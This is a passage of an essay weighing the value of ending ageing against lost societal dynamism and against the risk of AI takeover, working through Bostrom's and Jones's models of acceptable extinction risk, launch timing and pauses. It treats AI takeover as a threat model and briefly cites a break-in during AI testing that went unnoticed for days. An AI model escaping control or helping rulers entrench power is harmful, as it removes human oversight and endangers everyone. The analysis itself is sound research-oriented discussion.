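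A defender of the argument could answer that faster turnover brings diminishing benefits. Shortening lifespans from 80 years to 60 might gain little, while ending ageing would cut turnover by a factor of 12.5. That seems reasonable, but it gives little reason to oppose modest life extension, since turnover would fall by only a fifth if everyone lived to 100.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that an ideal society would have immortality, but that ours would be worse for it. Both guesses can be right if the danger comes from weak institutions, which an ideal society would have fixed. He suggests that people might ideally wait until society is mature enough to handle immortality, but thinks they might still want it now if the choice were now or never. That makes sense because a society that accepts immortality can still improve its institutions, while one that refuses it loses the benefit forever.

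### Whether dynamism can justify letting people die

If ageing kills about 40 million people a year, waiting 200 years to end it would mean 8 billion deaths. These people would die so that others could live in a more open society, and most of them would presumably not have agreed to that. Few people would think the 8.6% rise in outsiders' papers justifies letting star scientists die at 61.

The philosopher John Harris made a related objection in "Intimations of Immortality" (*Science*, 2000). He considered a policy he called "generational cleansing", under which society would decide how long people may reasonably live and then make sure they died to make room for new generations. He asked how a society could deliberately cut worthwhile lives short and still claim to regard life as sacred.

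Harris's objection is strongest against forcing people to die or banning a treatment that works. Choosing not to fund research seems less bad, because governments also leave many other useful treatments unfunded. But the difference becomes much smaller if officials withhold money because they want people to keep dying. Another button example in the replies to Cotton-Barratt illustrates this: everyone has a button that gives them one more year of youth, and you have one that disables theirs. It would be hard to defend pressing yours as merely failing to help.

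On a person-affecting view, the argument from dynamism almost certainly fails. Someone with 40 years left would be better off in total living another 1,000 instead, unless stagnation made each year more than 96% worse. An AI takeover that killed that person would take away all their remaining years.

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, can answer that far more than 8 billion lives might be at stake. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's essay, one reader used admittedly made-up figures to argue that it would be a mistake to wait 200 years to reduce the risk of totalitarian lock-in from 0.4% to 0.39%. Bostrom's most conservative estimate is that the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives on Earth alone. If lock-in would destroy all their value, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points is worth a trillion lives. Even if each of the 8 billion people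 who die loses another 1,000 years, or about 12.5 lives of 80 years, the total is only 100 billion lives, so waiting would be right on these assumptions.

This calculation is too fragile to justify so many deaths. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of lock-in by just 0.001 percentage points, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If people with centuries ahead of them took slightly more care to prevent extinction, the same arithmetic would make ending ageing urgent. Waiting would also be justified only if nothing less deadly could achieve the same reduction, and limits on how long people hold power could probably achieve much of it.

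Longtermists don't have to accept every conclusion of such calculations. Bostrom's advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is only a rule of thumb, and he accepts that people have other moral aims. MacAskill says that people should weigh long-run benefits against duties to those now alive, and notes that these duties generally favour work on survival. Preventing AI takeover would protect both present and future people, whereas withholding a cure for ageing would sacrifice present people for an uncertain benefit to future ones.

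## Ending ageing as a reason to accept risk from AI

Advanced AI could both end ageing and take over, so the two risks are linked. A superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might speed up medical research enough that people now alive would stop ageing. If it had the wrong goals, it might kill them instead. Refusing to build it avoids that danger, but people would keep dying of old age until someone found another cure.

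In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to work out how much risk from AI would be worth accepting to end ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day from ageing and other causes. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

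### The 97% result

Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number they would have after a successful launch, and *x* the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*)*L*₁ is greater than *L*₀, or

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With *L*₁ at 1,400 years, the limit is 97%.

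When a reader of the online version took this result to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only what happens to life expectancy under the stated assumptions. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40, but few people would choose it over a normal life.

The limit is so high almost entirely because ageing ends. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%. Better lives also raise it. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year before and after launch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death, the rule becomes

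*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Doubling the quality of life raises the limit from 33% to 67% in the 20-year case, but only from 97% to 99% if ageing ends.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, which gives 40 more years on average, and a 0.07% chance afterwards. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. On these assumptions, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

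(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ)

where λ is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting loses as much as it gains.

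The table shows some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

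Long waits are unnecessary when safety progress is fast, and they often achieve little when it is very slow. The top row shows an alarming result of very slow progress, which is that people should immediately accept a 50% chance of killing everyone because waiting would hardly improve the odds.

The constant 2.5% death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time, whereas the constant rate puts many of them in the first few years. With a 0.75% death rate and risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. The right figure would rise as today's population grew older, but for the next decade or so the model probably favours launching too early.

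Bostrom also considers what happens if people discount future years by 3% a year. Centuries of extra life then count for much less, and the highest risk at which launching AI now is better than never launching it falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years. The best wait drops back to nothing if life after launch would be twice as good. Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. This lengthens most waits somewhat but doesn't change the general pattern.

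### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom advises developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. In one example, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, whether the system starts with a 20% or 50% risk of catastrophe.

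The same reasoning can favour speeding up. Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, the risk now is 50%, and early safety research reduces it by 5% a year. If people could choose the date, their best option under the model would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 8.7 years before it would otherwise exist.

That conclusion holds only if developers can study a dangerous system without losing control of it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they can, since it happened during testing and OpenAI took days to notice. A pause also helps only if developers act on what they learn. Bostrom models safety tests that let people launch early if a system passes and delay if it fails, but he notes that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers are willing to change their plans.

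He thinks a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. AI work might move to military projects or less careful countries, and computers would keep improving, so AI progress could be more sudden when the pause ended. A worldwide ban might become permanent, and enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. In that case, trying to avoid AI takeover would create the kind of rigid society that critics of longer lives fear.

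### Why longer life justifies more risk than higher income

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. (This is Charles Jones, whose earlier work dealt with growth and safety.) He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, AI raises growth to *g* a year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

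δ × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, they should start, because 6% is less than 10%. As they get richer, they value their lives more, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, they should never start.

The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures a year's well-being as

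*u* = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where *c* is consumption, *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*, and people should use the AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction in total. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

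The answers differ so much because well-being has an upper bound when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and *c* set to 1 for the average American today, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. That person's well-being is 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. Infinite income would make a year of life only a sixth better, which isn't worth a large chance of losing every future year.

Longer life is an exception because each extra year adds another 6 or 7 units. In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

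| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. The model discounts future well-being at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant level of well-being worth a third more and justifies a 25% risk even without any economic gain. If AI cut the death rate to 0.07% instead of 0.5%, the 29.0% limit would rise to about 50%. That is far below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because Jones discounts the future and starts with people who already live to 100 on average.

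Caring more about the distant future makes people more cautious about AI if it doesn't lengthen lives, but can make them less cautious if it does. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would enjoy longer lives too.

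The 91% figure depends on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. If births halved to keep the population the same size, the total number of years lived would not change, and the planner would accept no risk. A population that doesn't age must eventually grow very slowly, so the long-run case for risking extinction to extend lives is much weaker than the 91% figure suggests.

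Jones also leaves out safety research, and he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view would justify more caution.

### Who decides, and who benefits

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism. Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what living people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but it fits the common dislike of betting one's life on a coin toss.

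Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient chooses for themselves, while a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. On the forum where he posted the paper, Bostrom told another critic that an analysis can inform a decision regardless of who should make it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether consent is needed. A majority vote would also have losers because, as Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

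The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the same discussion that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live, such as whether their children are happy and whether the world survives. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. He said he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics, not endorsing the person-affecting view as a whole.

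Another critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had applied the same rule, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments already put much more weight on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The critic rightly replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

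Even a modest concern for future people removes most of the case for hurrying advanced AI. One reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who think only of themselves do best to wait eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. The more generous group would wait 11 years, which lowers their life expectancy to 1,008 years but cuts the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%.

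The model also doesn't account for who gets the extra years. A reader pointed out that if only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would be about 1 in 80,000. But if one person in ten benefited, the average would be 176 years and the highest risk worth taking would be 77%, even though nine people in ten would face the danger and gain nothing. The paper says that some countries and people might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside its scope.

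Some readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as powerful people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's rule excludes such outcomes by assuming that life after a successful launch is worth living. If that life were as bad as present life is good, ending ageing would make things worse by prolonging it. A 5% chance of 1,400 bad years would cancel out 70 good ones, which is more than the average person now has left.

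### Adding a loss of dynamism

Neither Bostrom nor Jones counts the possibility that a society without ageing would become less dynamic. Bostrom's model could include the effect on people now alive as a lower quality of life after launch.

| Quality of a year after launch, compared with now | Highest risk that leaves total quality of life no worse |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 97% |
| Half as good | 94% |
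| One-tenth as good | 71% |
| 3% as good | 5% |

As with the 1,000-year life in the previous section, even severe stagnation would hardly change the result. The effect would be larger for someone who discounts the future or places little value on a long, dull life.

In Jones's model, stagnation means lower growth. If AI halved the death rate but growth then stopped, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 29.0% to 18.8% when γ is 2. The fall is modest because, at that value, people who are already well off gain little from getting richer. With logarithmic utility, where extra income keeps more of its value, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 59% to 12.5%. So how much people should worry about stagnation for their own sake depends heavily on how much they would gain from further growth.

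On an impersonal view, lock-in can be treated as a further risk of catastrophe. If *x* is the chance that AI destroys the future and *f* is the expected share of the future's value lost through lock-in after ageing ends, the expected share that remains is (1 − *x*)(1 − *f*). If *x* is 5% and *f* is 0.05%, as in the previous section's invented example, the total expected loss rises from 5% to about 5.05%. With these figures, lock-in would add little to the case against launching AI.

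The loss of dynamism would matter even less for the timing of a launch. If a launch in 2060 would end ageing just as surely as one in 2030, the loss occurs either way, and waiting reduces it only if societies use the time to prepare, for instance by adopting term limits. But waiting could reduce *x* a lot, and Bostrom's own "Astronomical Waste" implies that a few decades' delay would lose almost nothing of value on an impersonal view. The wish to end ageing is therefore a strong reason to accept risk from AI on a person-affecting view, but a weak one on an impersonal view.

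### If ageing is cured first

If a cure for ageing arrived before superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting to build superintelligence. The table applies Bostrom's basic model to a system whose risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly risk of death while waiting | Risk at the best time to launch | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
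| 0.5% | 3.9% | 24 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 50 years |
| 0.07%, the same as after launch | zero | forever |

In the last row, superintelligence would add no extra years of life, so no risk is worth taking. In his fuller models it would also make life better, which remains a reason to launch eventually. In the earlier example, where the risk was 50% and the best pause was 1.3 years, curing ageing first lengthens the best pause to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years for people who discount the future less.

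Confidence that a cure was coming could be enough to justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching advanced AI, because that wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now.

A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a cure is without superintelligence, although that likelihood could change his answer considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them, would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. But he noted that medical progress has been slow and that hardly anyone uses cryonics. AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, which he sees as another reason for any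 pause to come as late as possible.

Curing ageing first could therefore reduce the risk from AI, and that benefit might outweigh the harm from slower generational turnover. In the previous section's invented figures, takeover destroys 90% of the future's value. Cutting its probability from 5% to 4% would preserve 0.9% of that value in expectation, which is 18 times the 0.05% expected loss from lock-in. Slower turnover would also not change the age structure much during a wait of a few decades, though it could keep some elderly dictators in power.

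This benefit depends on people using the extra time. AI companies also compete for money and prestige, and governments compete for military power. A cure for ageing would remove none of these motives. It would mainly weaken the argument that every year of caution means tens of millions of deaths.

### If AI comes first

AI that can do research would make the turnover of human scientists matter less. Jones notes that once machines can produce ideas, the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit growth. Developers can replace a model within months, and a new model has no career or reputation to protect. The crude estimate from the deaths of star scientists was that if stars never died, their fields would lose about 27% of outsiders' most-cited papers. If AI did 90% of research and established scientists didn't deter AI research, the loss would be less than 3% of all such papers.

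AI systems that do research might not be very independent of established views. They learn from the existing literature, and many copies of one model could overlook the same ideas. Senior people could still choose which questions the systems work on and which results get funding. Developers could train models to challenge established views, but only if someone wanted such models.

AI is a much poorer substitute for new voters and leaders. It could help people find mistakes in their moral views, but people would still have to listen, and a ruler could use it to stay in power. Letting AI make moral and political decisions would bring change only by taking power from people. AI is therefore most likely to make up for slower turnover in science and the economy, where the evidence that slower turnover does serious harm is weaker anyway.

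Will Bradshaw's test is how likely humans are to still be making the important decisions in 50 to 150 years. If humans had a 2% chance each year of permanently losing that role, they would have a 36% chance of still holding it after 50 years and a 5% chance after 150. Most of the harm from slower turnover, which takes a century or more to build up, would then never happen.

The test shouldn't lead people to ignore the early decades, because the humans who hand over decisions to AI systems may also choose the values those systems follow. The worry also remains if AI goes well. An AI takeover would make human turnover irrelevant, but if AI ended ageing and stayed under human control, the people in charge could keep power for centuries and use AI to help enforce their decisions.
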